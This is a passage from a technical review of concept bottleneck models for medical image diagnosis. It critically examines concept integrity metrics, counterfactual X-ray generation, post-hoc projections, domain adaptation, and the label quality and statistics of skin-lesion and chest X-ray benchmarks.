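where $A_k$ is the $k$th of $K$ groups and $\phi(k)$ is the concept it matches best. (A tiny constant in the denominator, omitted here, prevents division by zero.) Concept coverage, $CC$, is the share of a concept's relevant filters that lie in its main group, averaged over concepts. The concept integrity score is $\sqrt{GC \cdot CC}$.

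Suppose a group of four filters belongs to the veil. Three correlate with the veil more than with any other concept, and the fourth has a correlation of 0.2 with the veil and 0.8 with streaks. The group's coherence is $(1+1+1+0.25)/4$, or 0.81. If five filters in the whole network are relevant to the veil and three are in this group, coverage is 0.6. With only this group and this concept, the integrity score would be 0.70.

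The researchers compared an ordinary bottleneck, a concept embedding model and a bottleneck that they had trained to form distinct filter groups. They then covered the backgrounds of the test images. The table shows how much accuracy fell, as a percentage of its original value:

| Images | Model | Integrity score | Fall in concept accuracy | Fall in class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Ordinary | 0.500 | 6.09% | 44.87% |
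| Birds | Embedding | 0.362 | 5.89% | 48.51% |
| Birds | Trained for grouping | 0.617 | 5.45% | 41.50% |
| Animals | Ordinary | 0.406 | 3.33% | 40.00% |
| Animals | Embedding | 0.353 | 3.08% | 52.11% |
| Animals | Trained for grouping | 0.439 | 2.75% | 28.57% |
| Faces | Ordinary | 0.341 | 3.93% | 41.32% |
| Faces | Embedding | 0.367 | 3.34% | 49.71% |
| Faces | Trained for grouping | 0.403 | 2.75% | 30.40% |

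The model trained for grouping had the highest integrity score and the smallest losses on all three datasets. Between the other two models, a higher score did not always go with smaller losses. On birds and animals, the embedding model had a lower integrity score than the ordinary bottleneck but lost slightly less concept accuracy. On faces, it had a higher score but lost more class accuracy. Each result comes from a single training run.

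In every row, class accuracy fell proportionally far more than concept accuracy. Small errors across many concepts could add up to cause this, or the head could have relied on background information in the exact values of the scores. Testing the same heads on rounded scores would help separate the two explanations.

Huang and colleagues then replaced concept scores with correct and incorrect values. Correct values raised accuracy more in the model trained for grouping than in the embedding model, and incorrect values lowered it more. Huang and colleagues conclude that models with higher integrity respond more strongly to interventions. But the ordinary bottleneck gained at least as much from correct values as the model trained for grouping, despite having a lower integrity score. They also explain the link by saying that an intervention on a concept changes the right filters. This is wrong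 for a bottleneck, because the intervention overwrites the score after the filters have been applied.

The integrity score can't detect the ruler either. If rulers and streaks always occur together, a filter that responds to rulers correlates perfectly with the streak labels. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that high integrity may reflect such shortcuts. The score also depends on the number of groups. Their bird model's score fell from 0.693 with 8 groups to 0.383 with 64, so only scores computed with the same number of groups are comparable.

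### Generating an image with one finding changed

Masking can only take evidence away. A generative model can also add a finding, which makes it possible to present the encoder with the same chest with and without an effusion. Let $x^{i+}$ and $x^{i-}$ be versions of an image with and without finding $i$. The average response of concept score $j$ is

$$R_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[g_j(x^{i+}) - g_j(x^{i-})\big]$$

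This is the causal effect that Goyal and colleagues measured by recoloring bars, applied to a concept score instead of a class. If each score reflects its own finding, $R_{ii}$ is large and the other entries are near zero. Suppose adding an effusion raises the effusion score by 0.6 and the enlarged-heart score by 0.3. The encoder may not separate the two findings, or the generator may have also enlarged the heart, and someone has to look at the images to find out which.

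Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *CoRPA*, generated chest X-rays with altered findings, although they used them to test ordinary classifiers rather than concept models. They worked with MIMIC-CXR images and took the findings from the radiologists' reports. The procedure has four steps:

1. Convert the report into a list of 17 yes-or-no findings.
2. Change the list. One kind of edit swaps findings within the same disease, for example replacing "fluid" with "meniscus sign", another indication of an effusion. Another kind adds findings from a second disease.
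3. Delete or insert sentences so that the report matches the new list.
4. Give the edited report to an image generator, which draws a new X-ray.

They made four such images for each of 3,590 test X-rays and ran seven classifiers on them. For edits within a disease, they counted a classifier as wrong if it did not predict the original disease, which happened in 47.3% of cases on average. For edits that added a disease, they counted a classifier as wrong unless its two highest-scoring classes were the original disease and the added one. The classifiers were wrong in 88.2% of these cases.

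These failure rates are hard to interpret. The generator starts from text, so nothing in the procedure preserves the patient's ribs, body size, position or pacemaker, or the image's brightness. The edited text can also contain more than the intended change, because Rafferty and colleagues took the inserted sentences from other patients' reports and allowed sentences that mentioned one additional finding.

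The generated images may not have shown the findings clearly, either. The classifiers' average AUC was between 0.65 and 0.85 on real X-rays but between 0.52 and 0.55 on generated ones, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. This could mean that the classifiers are fragile or that the generator rendered the findings poorly. Testing the classifiers on images generated from unedited reports would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers did not report such a test.

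The rule for success adds to the problem. "Healthy" was one of the six classes, and all four images generated for each healthy patient came from edits that added a disease. Success therefore required the classifier to rank both "healthy" and the added disease, such as "pneumonia", in its top two, although under the researchers' own labeling rule a patient with a disease finding is never labeled healthy. Images of healthy patients made up 6,480 of the 14,360 generated images.

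To apply the method to a concept model, researchers would need to use the same random seed to generate one image from the original report and one from the edited report. A radiologist who doesn't know which is which should then record all the findings in both. Researchers can compare the change in each of the encoder's scores with what the radiologist saw.

### Post-hoc concept models

The link between image and score is especially uncertain in a post-hoc concept model, which adds concepts to a network trained without them. The original network stays frozen and turns each image into a list of activations, $a$. A concept projection then computes each score from these activations, often as a weighted sum, and a newly trained head predicts the diagnosis from the scores.

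This design lets developers avoid labeling concepts in their own images by hand. They can learn the projection from another dataset that already has concept labels, or have a vision-language model label their images. Schmalwasser and colleagues examined what goes wrong in each case. They call a projection faithful if it minimizes the expected error against the true concepts on images from the task itself. This definition is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's because it covers only whether a score measures its named concept, not whether the score produced the output.

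They used synthetic images of single objects, such as a red striped square, in 36 classes. Because the true concepts and the rule linking them to the classes were known, they could replace the trained head with the correct rule. This is the reverse of $S_{\text{int}}$, which gives the true concepts to the model's own head. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Source of concept labels | Match with training labels | Match with true concepts | Class, trained head | Class, correct rule |
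|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, task images | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels, very different images | 98 | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 75 | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 79 | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 85 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 74 | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained head classified almost every image correctly in all six cases. It had learned to use whatever scores it received, as had the heads trained on random projections. Accuracy on the concept dataset is also misleading, since the projection learned on very different images was 98% accurate on that dataset but 77% accurate on the task.

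#### Concepts learned on other data

The failure in the second row comes from covariate shift, which means that the images look different although the concept's definition is the same. A projection for "blue-whitish veil" learned on dermoscopy images might fail on ordinary photographs for this reason. Schmalwasser and colleagues use a bound from earlier theory:

$$\text{error on task} \;\le\; \text{error on other data} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat{d} + \text{terms for sample size and shared difficulty}$$

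The estimate of the divergence $\hat{d}$ comes from a classifier trained to distinguish the two sets of images by their activations. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, then $\hat{d} \approx 2(1 - 2\epsilon)$. A classifier that guesses at random gives 0, and one that is wrong 5% of the time gives 1.8. At 1.8, the bound allows an average concept error of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound is more useful for ranking datasets than for predicting an error rate.

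The divergence ranked the synthetic datasets well, with a correlation above 0.9 with the actual errors. A hospital could compute it without its own concept labels. But the classifier may separate two sets of images by a feature unrelated to the concept, such as a scanner mark, and give a false alarm. The measure also can't detect that two hospitals define a finding differently, because it uses only the images.

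#### Labels from a vision-language model

Automatic labels fail in another way. If $\tilde{c}$ is the automatic label and $c^*$ the true one, a projection trained on $\tilde{c}$ is faithful, under the researchers' assumptions, when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c} - c^*) \otimes a\big] = 0$$

This multiplies each label error by each activation and averages over the images. The average is zero if the labels are right or if their errors are unrelated to anything the network detects, so a quarter of the labels could be randomly wrong with little effect on the table's third row. Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel. For example, if a model labels images "boat" whenever it detects water, the projection learns to detect water.

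The researchers therefore report the average size of the label errors and their correlation with the activations, and treat a projection as unfaithful when both are large. Computing either measure requires some true labels, so a hospital would have to pay an expert to label a sample of images.

The correlations in the table should be interpreted with caution. Grounding DINO ranked best of the three automatic labelers by this criterion, with the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3). Its projection also matched the true concepts best. Yet with the correct rule it classified only 4% of images correctly, barely above the 3% expected from guessing. Grounding DINO often failed to detect concepts that were present, which only slightly lowers the accuracy of the concept labels when most concepts are absent from any given image. The same would happen with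 rare clinical findings, so researchers should report how often each finding is detected when it is present.

A third measure, the cosine similarity between the learned concept direction and the ideal one, was also inconsistent. It fell from 0.96 to 0.47 when the concept images looked very different, as it should have. But it was only 0.02 for the projection trained with random label errors, even though that projection matched the true concepts 98% of the time.

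#### Concepts without names

Some post-hoc methods discover concepts in a trained network instead of starting from a list. To evaluate these concepts, researchers build a surrogate, a model that predicts the network's output from them. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that earlier surrogates were too complex. They use a linear one and compare its outputs with the network's across all classes, whereas earlier work considered only the predicted class. They also propose checking that any such measure scores random concepts lower than real ones, a test that earlier surrogates failed. Passing this test would show that the concepts capture the network's computation, but a doctor would still need evidence that a discovered concept corresponds to the clinical finding it is named after.

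### A new hospital or camera

When a hospital installs a trained model, the encoder meets new cameras and patients while the head stays the same. This alone can change the results of an intervention test. Suppose a new camera makes bluish areas look grayer, so that the encoder gives the veil in the earlier worked example 0.4 instead of 0.8. The streaks stay at 0.2 and the network at 0.7:

| | Old camera | New camera |
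|---|---|---|
| Melanoma probability | 0.574 | 0.426 |
| After correcting the veil to 1 | 0.646 (+0.072) | 0.646 (+0.220) |
| After removing the veil | 0.289 (−0.285) | 0.289 (−0.137) |

The model now seems to rely on the veil three times as much according to the correction test, but half as much according to the removal test, even though its head has not changed. An intervention result from one hospital therefore doesn't carry over to another unless the concept scores have a similar distribution in both.

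*CONDA* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a concept model can fail after such a move. The concept scores may change even though the findings have not, as with the new camera. The findings may occur in new combinations that the head handles badly. Or the concept set may lack a concept needed to classify the new images.

The loss of accuracy varies widely. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, the average accuracy across classes changed by less than 3 percentage points for three kinds of concept model (from 89.1% to 89.7%, from 97.0% to 95.0% and from 94.2% to 91.8%). On photographs of land and water birds with the usual backgrounds swapped, the first model's accuracy fell from 97.8% to 32.0%. That model's concept set contained no concepts related to birds, so it had been classifying birds by their surroundings.

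CONDA adapts the model without new labels, using class predictions from two other classifiers built on the same network. It adjusts the concept projection so that the scores resemble those of the predicted class in the original data, refits the head, and adds a few new concepts. This raised accuracy on the birds with swapped backgrounds from 32.0% to 60.7%. On Camelyon17, it raised accuracy for two of the models but lowered it for the third from 95.0% to 92.5%.

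After adaptation, land-related concepts counted as evidence for "waterbird", which Choi and colleagues present as a successful adjustment to the new data. An explanation that reported this would be faithful to the new head, but the model still relies on the background, with the original association reversed. The added concepts are more encouraging, since three of the five corresponded to feathers, wings and beaks.

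In medicine, adjusting the projection to a guessed class also risks giving the concept score information about the diagnosis that did not come from the finding. If the guess is melanoma, the method pushes the veil score toward its usual value for melanomas, whether or not the lesion has a veil.

### Does better accuracy after editing concepts mean better explanations?

He, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, adapt a concept model to a new image source by editing its concept scores. They record the average and spread of each concept's scores for each class in the original data, then compare these with scores from a few labeled images from the new source. If a concept's scores have become too variable in more than half of the classes, the method sets its score to zero from then on. If they are too variable in fewer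 classes and the concept is normally present in one of those classes, the method doubles its score.

They trained one model on Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of skin photographs, with 22 concepts. They then tested it on the Diverse Dermatology Images, which cover more skin tones and rarer diseases:

| Version | Accuracy on original data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75.28% | 65.72% |
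| Fine-tuned on 8 new images per class | 61.40% | 69.65% |
| Edited scores, 4 new images per class | 74.53% | 70.28% |

The edits were less successful on white blood cells. One model's accuracy on a new dataset rose from 16.73% to 59.55%, but its F1 score, which penalizes poor detection of some classes, was only 24.20%. Fine-tuning gave 83.43% accuracy and an F1 score of 75.83%.

The paper also claims better faithfulness, based on heatmaps that became more concentrated on the lesion or cell. But the edits happen after the encoder, so the encoder responds to the image exactly as before. For a linear head with weights $W$ and constants $b$, multiplying the scores by a fixed mask $m$ gives

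$$W(m \odot \hat{c}) + b = \big(W\,\mathrm{diag}(m)\big)\,\hat{c} + b$$

The right-hand side is the original set of scores with a different head. Setting a concept's score to zero has the same effect as removing its weight, and doubling the score has the same effect as doubling the weight. The gain in accuracy shows that the new weights suit the new images better. If the streak score responds to rulers and the new hospital uses none, deleting that score may well improve the diagnosis, but the encoder still can't detect streaks.

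A conference reviewer objected that the concept explanations remain unreliable after a large shift. He and colleagues replied, without giving figures, that correcting concepts improved the edited skin model on both the old and new data, while the fine-tuned model gained little or got worse. Even a steep intervention curve would show only that the head responds well to true concept values, which come from an expert rather than the encoder.

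Both skin datasets have concept labels, so a more direct check would compare the scores with the labels before and after the edits. Setting a concept's score to zero makes it wrong for every patient who has the finding, and doubling a probability of 0.6 gives 1.2, which is not a probability. The diagnosis can therefore improve while the concept scores become less accurate descriptions of the patient.

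## Skin-lesion benchmarks

The result of correcting a concept depends on how the expert assigned its label. For skin lesions, most of these labels come from four public datasets:

| Dataset | Size | Concepts | What researchers usually keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 1,011 cases | Seven criteria for recognizing melanoma | 827 cases: 575 nevi (moles) and 252 melanomas |
| PH2 | 200 images | Seven attributes linked to melanoma | All the images, but only the five concepts shared with Derm7pt |
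| SkinCon | 3,230 images, plus 656 from a second source | 48 general terms for skin findings | 22 concepts that appear in at least 50 images |
| HAM10000 | 10,015 images | 18 features, added later | Some or all of the images with concept labels |

Cutting Derm7pt to 827 cases removes 184 lesions with other diagnoses, so models tested on the reduced set only have to distinguish melanoma from nevi (moles). PH2 contains 80 common nevi, 80 atypical nevi and 40 melanomas, and researchers usually merge the two kinds of nevus. In their descriptions of these two datasets, Bie and colleagues and *CoPA* treat the concept labels as ground truth without saying who assigned them or how many experts examined each lesion.

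The origin of SkinCon's labels is much clearer. According to *SkinCon* (Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023), two dermatologists drew up a list of terms such as "plaque", "scale" and "ulcer". One dermatologist with six years' experience then marked the terms that applied to each photograph. The main set of photographs comes from Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection taken from online atlases, and the second from Diverse Dermatology Images. The researchers first removed pictures without skin or a clear lesion, and the dermatologist flagged 460 poor images in the main set as unusable. *CoPA* reports 3,690 SkinCon images, which equals the 3,230 usable images in the main set plus the 460 flagged ones, so its developers may have trained and tested on images that the dermatologist had rejected.

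Chanda and colleagues (2024) added the concept labels to HAM10000. One later study used 3,445 biopsy-verified images of melanomas and nevi. Parisini and colleagues credit that study for their preprocessing but report 6,498 images, so two results on "HAM10000" may come from quite different samples. Parisini and colleagues also found that a linear head could diagnose these lesions almost perfectly from the 18 true concept labels. Correcting every concept on this dataset therefore comes close to giving the model the diagnosis. The labels could be this informative if annotators knew the diagnosis when they chose the features.

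### How often dermatologists agree

Daneshjou and colleagues checked SkinCon's labels in two ways. A second dermatologist reviewed the 1,082 concepts marked on 323 images and agreed with 1,056 (97.6%). This reviewer saw the first dermatologist's answers and judged only those concepts, so the figure doesn't account for findings the first dermatologist missed. In the second check, two other dermatologists labeled 956 images independently and agreed with the original labels 94% of the time (92% on the Fitzpatrick images).

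The second figure sounds high, but most concepts are absent from most images. SkinCon's published counts add up to about 3.1 marked concepts per usable Fitzpatrick image, out of 48. If the agreement figure covers all 48 yes-or-no answers, someone who marked nothing on any image would have agreed with about 93.5% of the labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

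Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two dermatologists each mark 6.5% of the concepts at random, they agree 87.8% of the time. An observed agreement of 92% then gives a kappa of only 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These figures apply to clinical terms and don't establish how well dermatologists agree on dermoscopic criteria such as an atypical pigment network. Even if two experts agreed on each of Derm7pt's seven criteria 90% of the time, with agreement on each criterion independent of the others, they would disagree on at least one criterion in 52% of lesions. Some of the "errors" that an intervention corrects may therefore be answers that another dermatologist would have given.

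Judging a lesion's size from a photograph is also subjective, as Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge, and only size separates a macule (a flat lesion less than 1 cm across) from a patch (a larger one). If an expert changes "macule" to "patch", the model may have correctly identified the lesion as flat and only gotten its size wrong.

### Grades that exclude one another

In Derm7pt, the pigment network is either absent, typical or atypical. Streaks, pigmentation, and dots and globules are each either absent, regular or irregular. Researchers code these grades in different ways, and the choice affects what an intervention does.

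*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) codes each criterion as 0 if absent, 0.5 if typical or regular, and 1 if atypical or irregular. With a linear head, if an atypical pigment network adds 1 to the melanoma logit, a typical one has to add 0.5, although dermatologists regard a typical network as a sign of a harmless mole. Correcting the score from absent to typical would then raise the predicted probability of melanoma. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, because it can indicate either a typical network or uncertainty between no network and an atypical one.

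The same paper reports average concept AUCs of 0.822 and 0.849 for its two Derm7pt models, but counts every value above 0 as "present". A model could therefore score well by detecting pigment networks even if it can't tell typical networks from atypical ones, the distinction that matters for melanoma.

Separate yes-or-no scores for "typical" and "atypical" avoid the forced ordering, but an experimenter has to edit them together. In *CoPA*, the confidences for each criterion add up to 1, so when a criterion has two possible values, setting the correct one to 0 raises the other to 1. Its corruption test therefore replaces the correct finding with its opposite, which is a bigger change than removing the finding.

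### When "cannot be seen" becomes "absent"

When Shin and colleagues set bird concepts to 0 if annotators were unsure about them, the error rate rose to more than seven times its starting value. The same mistake is easy to make with SkinCon, because the dermatologist marked only the concepts that were present. An unmarked concept can therefore be absent, impossible to see in the photograph, or overlooked. Induration, a hardening of the skin, is usually detected by touch, and only 33 Fitzpatrick images have that label. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so a missing "erythema" label is weaker evidence of absence there. When researchers "correct" such a concept to 0, they enter it into the head as definitely absent, although the dermatologist didn't record that.

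On Derm7pt, *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* counts blood vessels as absent when they lie within an area of regression, where part of the lesion has faded. A doctor who sees those vessels would naturally correct the score to 1, but the model learned to give such lesions a 0. Combining datasets can also create false zeros. Two of Derm7pt's criteria, pigmentation and vascular structures, are missing from the concepts that researchers use on PH2, and filling in zeros would mark these unrecorded concepts as absent.

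When the expert can't tell whether a concept is present, it is safer to keep the model's own score. The labeling interface then needs a third option for "can't tell", and researchers should report how often experts used it.

### Giving every image its class's usual findings

In the bird dataset, researchers usually replace each photograph's labels with the majority labels for its species. If more than half of the crow images are labeled as having black wings, every crow image gets that label. This removes many labeling mistakes, and Shin and colleagues found that it makes corrections far more effective. With majority labels, correcting all the concepts reduced the error to zero.

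Every bird of a species has the same list of concepts, so a complete list can identify the species and give the model information that isn't in the photograph. This helps explain why random corrections stopped working with the original labels, and why the false label "black" helped with the few black terns that have white underparts.

The effect would be more extreme with two skin diagnoses. Suppose 60% of melanomas and 20% of nevi have irregular streaks (invented figures). Majority labels would mark streaks as present in every melanoma and absent in every nevus, so correcting this one concept would reveal every diagnosis. With accurate labels for each image, a model that relied on streaks alone would miss 40% of the melanomas and raise a false alarm for 20% of the nevi. Majority labels would also assign melanomas with little pigment whatever pigment findings most melanomas have.

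SkinCon labels each image separately, so it avoids this problem as long as researchers don't change the labels. The problem is more likely when researchers have only a textbook description of each disease, or ask a language model to write one, and apply it to every image with that diagnosis. These descriptions can be useful prompts, but they aren't observations of a patient, so researchers shouldn't use them as the true concept values in an intervention test.

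### Corrections on SkinCon

Shin and colleagues published an early intervention test on SkinCon in 2023. They used the 22 common concepts to predict whether a lesion was malignant, and randomly split the images into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The smaller class made up 13% of the images, so they weighted the classes differently in training and reported the average of the two classes' error rates, which is 50% for random guessing.

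The average error was still around 29% after every concept had been corrected. When the head was trained on the encoder's scores, either sequentially or jointly, corrections raised the error under every rule tested for choosing the concepts. In joint training, four weights on concept accuracy were tried, from 0.01 to 5, and none helped.

They suggested that 22 concepts may be too few for the diagnosis, that other features of the dataset may contribute, and that the jointly trained models may have relied on leaked information. The 29% supports the first suggestion, because full correction removes the effect of the encoder's mistakes. However, their head was a single layer, and a more flexible one might have done better with the same labels. They also merged 114 disease labels into two classes, so lesions with very different findings share a diagnosis. In their synthetic data, more variation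 in the concepts within a class raised the error both before and after correction.

The joint models' low error before correction may have another cause. Shin and colleagues started from DeepDerm, a network that other researchers had trained on a large collection of skin photographs. Daneshjou and colleagues warn that this collection overlaps with Fitzpatrick 17k, so they ran their own DeepDerm experiments on Diverse Dermatology Images. If DeepDerm had already seen some of the test images, predictions from those images would look too accurate, and replacing predicted concepts with true ones would look more harmful than it is. The 29% isn't affected, because it doesn't depend on the encoder.

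Newer work on SkinCon mostly reports how well models predict the concepts. *Open-Linguistic Concept Unified Learning for Cross-Site Interpretable Dermatology Image Diagnosis* (2026) reports concept F1 scores of 0.778 on Derm7pt and 0.820 on SkinCon for its model, UniCon. Concept scores alone can't establish the paper's claim that the diagnosis rests on "genuine evidence rather than spurious correlations". The closest thing to a newer intervention result is He and colleagues' statement, given without figures, that corrections improved their edited skin model.

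Even the concept scores are hard to compare between papers. The UniCon paper reports an F1 score of 0.811 for MICA on SkinCon's concepts, but Bie and colleagues, who developed MICA, reported 0.638. Different data splits or averaging methods could explain a gap this large.

Accuracy on SkinCon's concepts is also misleading because always giving the more common answer for each of the 22 concepts would be right about 89% of the time. In the comparison by Bie and colleagues, two earlier methods scored 86.4% and 89.0%, no better than that baseline, and MICA scored 91.7%.

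### A language model as the head

In *A two-step concept-based approach for enhanced interpretability and trust*, Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2025) replaced the usual classification head with a language model. A vision-language model first compares the image with a list of concepts. The names of concepts that score above a threshold go into a prompt, and the language model chooses between nevus and melanoma. A doctor can correct the model by editing the prompt, and neither model needs further training.

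To simulate such corrections, they replaced all the predicted concepts with the datasets' true labels. The 2024 preprint gives the results as balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of nevi that the model diagnoses correctly:

| Language model | Concepts | PH2 | Derm7pt | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMed-Llama 3 (medical) | Predicted | 64.3% | 60.5% | 61.0% |
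| MMed-Llama 3 (medical) | True | 75.3% | 81.1% | 80.0% |
| Mistral 7B (general) | Predicted | 67.2% | 67.9% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B (general) | True | 73.4% | 72.6% | 58.0% |

The gains are large, but they may not come entirely from correcting mistakes. The predicted concepts came from the vision-language model's list, while the true ones came from each dataset's list. The edit therefore changed which findings the prompt covered as well as whether they were correct. A better comparison would first have the vision-language model predict the dataset's concepts, then replace those predictions with the true labels.

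Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which diagnoses improved. With predicted concepts, the medical model detected 89% of the melanomas in Derm7pt but misclassified 68% of the nevi as melanomas. Detecting the remaining melanomas could have added at most 5.5 points to its balanced accuracy, so at least 15 points of the 20.6-point gain came from misclassifying fewer nevi.

The two language models received the same true concept labels, but their results on HAM10000 differ by 22 points because they turn those labels into a diagnosis differently. A linear head can diagnose HAM10000 lesions almost perfectly from true concepts, though Parisini and colleagues tested it on a larger sample. The language models therefore probably failed to use much of the information in the labels, and a better encoder can't fix that problem.

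### How many images changed?

*CoPA*'s gains of 0.5 and 1.1 percentage points on Derm7pt come from three runs on about 124 test images, or 372 diagnoses in all. The reported accuracies correspond closely to 320 correct diagnoses with no corrections, 322 after one correction and 324 after two.

The same images appear before and after the edit, so the right test is a paired one. McNemar's test ignores every diagnosis that stayed right or stayed wrong. It counts the $b$ diagnoses that became right and the $c$ that became wrong, and asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven:

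$$p = \min\left(1,\; 2\sum_{i=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{i}\,\frac{1}{2^{\,b+c}}\right)$$

*CoPA* gives only the net change, $b - c$. For a given net change, $p$ is lowest when every changed diagnosis went the same way, so this table shows the strongest evidence that the published figures could represent:

| Edit | Net change in 372 diagnoses | Lowest possible $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| One concept corrected | +2 | 0.5 |
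| Two concepts corrected | +4 | 0.125 |
| One concept corrupted | −9 | 0.004 |
| Two concepts corrupted | −12 | 0.0005 |

The calculation treats the three runs as independent, which favors finding a significant gain if the runs share test images. Even so, neither gain reaches the usual threshold of 0.05. The losses from corruption may well be real, but confirming this would require knowing how many diagnoses became right and how many became wrong. In a single run of 124 images, at least six diagnoses would have to change, all in the same direction, to reach the threshold, which is a gain of 4.8 points.

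A bootstrap interval shows the range of gains compatible with the data:

1. Draw 124 images at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and keep each image's "before" and "after" diagnoses together.
2. Calculate the change in accuracy for this sample.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the changes.

Suppose the corrections in one run made three wrong diagnoses right and two right diagnoses wrong, a net gain of 0.8 points. The interval would run from about −2.4 to +4.0 points, and the corrections would reduce accuracy in about a quarter of the samples. Images of the same patient should be drawn together because their results aren't independent.

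More test images would help, and Derm7pt's official split has 320. Bie and colleagues appear to have used that split for MICA, since they report the same number of training images, 346. *CoPA* compares its accuracy of 86.0% with the 83.9% that Bie and colleagues had published for a version of MICA without a concept bottleneck. The two models were therefore probably tested on different images, and a paired test between them is impossible.

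PH2 is even smaller. *CoPA*'s 98.9% accuracy on it is consistent with one mistake in 90 diagnoses over three runs, and MICA's 98.7% with two mistakes in 150. At these accuracies, an intervention test has very few mistakes to correct.

### Rare diagnoses, rare findings and skin tone

Overall accuracy can hide a failure to detect melanoma. In one of the comparisons by Patrício and colleagues, a linear head that used concepts from a general medical vision-language model correctly classified only 7 of the 101 melanomas in Derm7pt's test set but 217 of the 219 nevi, so 70% of its diagnoses were correct. Researchers should therefore plot intervention curves for melanomas and nevi separately.

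Of SkinCon's 22 common concepts, 12, including ulcers and visible small blood vessels (telangiectasia), appear in fewer than 5% of the Fitzpatrick images. These concepts are rare enough for the percentile rule to go wrong, and the test set contains few examples of each. "Bulla", a large blister, appears in 64 images, so a 15% test split would contain about ten of them.

A correct label can also be misleading when the presentation is rare. Daneshjou and colleagues fitted a post-hoc concept model whose head gave scars a weight of −0.711, making them evidence against malignancy. Many harmless conditions leave scars, but recurrent skin cancers often grow near the scar from earlier surgery. For a patient with such a recurrence, correctly marking the scar would lower the predicted probability of cancer. The researchers suspect that the dataset contained few of these cases.

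Derm7pt and PH2 lack dark skin tones, so intervention results on them don't show how a model responds to corrections for patients with dark skin. SkinCon is more varied. Its images from Fitzpatrick 17k, counting those flagged as unusable, include 1,738 of the two lightest skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, 1,350 of the middle two and 467 of the darkest two. Its 656 images from Diverse Dermatology Images are almost evenly divided among the three groups. Biopsies confirmed all the diagnoses for these 656 images, but not all of those in Fitzpatrick 17k.

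On Diverse Dermatology Images, the post-hoc concept model had an AUC of 0.643 for the lightest skin, 0.727 for the middle group and 0.542 for the darkest, where 0.5 is chance. Correcting the predicted concepts separately for each group would help show why performance differs. If the gap closed, the encoder was probably mispredicting concepts on dark skin. If it remained, the head or the concept set would more likely be the cause.

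Such a comparison needs more images than SkinCon's main set contains. A 15% test split would include about 70 images of the darkest skin types. If 13% of those showed malignant lesions, only nine would be malignant, and changing one diagnosis would shift the share of cancers detected by 11 percentage points.

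## Chest X-ray benchmarks

A dermatologist labeled SkinCon's concepts by looking at each photograph. In the two large chest X-ray datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, almost all the labels come from software that processed the radiologist's report without using the image. Correcting a concept score on these datasets therefore usually means replacing it with a label that software extracted from the report.

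### How software turns a report into labels

CheXpert contains 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital (Irvin, Rajpurkar et al., 2019, *CheXpert*). MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, contains 377,110 images from 227,827 examinations (Johnson, Pollard et al., 2019, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*). Both datasets have the same 14 labels. Twelve are pathologies, such as pneumonia, pleural effusion (fluid around a lung), pneumothorax (air around a lung), atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) and cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). The other two are "No Finding" and "Support Devices", which covers tubes, lines and pacemakers.

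The labeler is a rule-based program that Irvin and colleagues built. It works in three steps:

1. It finds every phrase that refers to one of the observations, using a list that radiologists compiled.
2. It classifies each mention as positive, uncertain or negative from the grammar of the sentence. "Cannot exclude pneumothorax" counts as uncertain, although a simpler rule would take "exclude" for a denial.
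3. It combines the mentions. One positive mention makes the label positive. Without one, an uncertain mention makes it uncertain, and if all the mentions are negative, the label is negative. A finding that the report doesn't mention stays blank.

For CheXpert, the labeler uses only the report's "impression", a short summary of the main results. Johnson and colleagues did the same for 83% of the MIMIC-CXR reports and used another section for the rest. Most of the resulting labels are blank, as these MIMIC-CXR figures show:

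| Finding | Positive | Uncertain | Negative | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 19.8% | 4.3% | 0.4% | about 75% |
| Pneumonia | 6.9% | 7.8% | 10.6% | about 74% |
| Pneumothorax | 4.1% | 0.4% | 18.6% | about 76% |
| Fracture | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.4% | about 97% |

The rows leave out the few reports on which two labeling programs disagreed. A concept model needs a number for every finding. If its developers enter both blanks and denials as 0, fewer than 1% of the zeros for atelectasis come from reports that deny it, compared with about 20% for pneumothorax. Radiologists who tried out the label categories for *CLEAR* (2025), a framework for evaluating radiology reports, pointed out that "unmentioned" overlaps heavily with "negative". A blank often means that the finding is absent, but it can also mean that the radiologist had no reason to mention it.

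### A target computed from the concepts

*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* and Laguna and colleagues both use "No Finding" as the diagnosis and the other 13 labels as the concepts. However, the labeler computes "No Finding" from those same labels. With $c_i$ for the label of pathology $i$, its published rule is

$$\text{No Finding} = 1 \iff \text{none of } c_1, \dots, c_{12} \text{ is positive or uncertain}$$

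Support devices are not pathologies, so they don't count. When no label is uncertain, a linear head can reproduce the rule:

$$\text{No Finding logit} = 5 - 10\sum_{i=1}^{12} c_i$$

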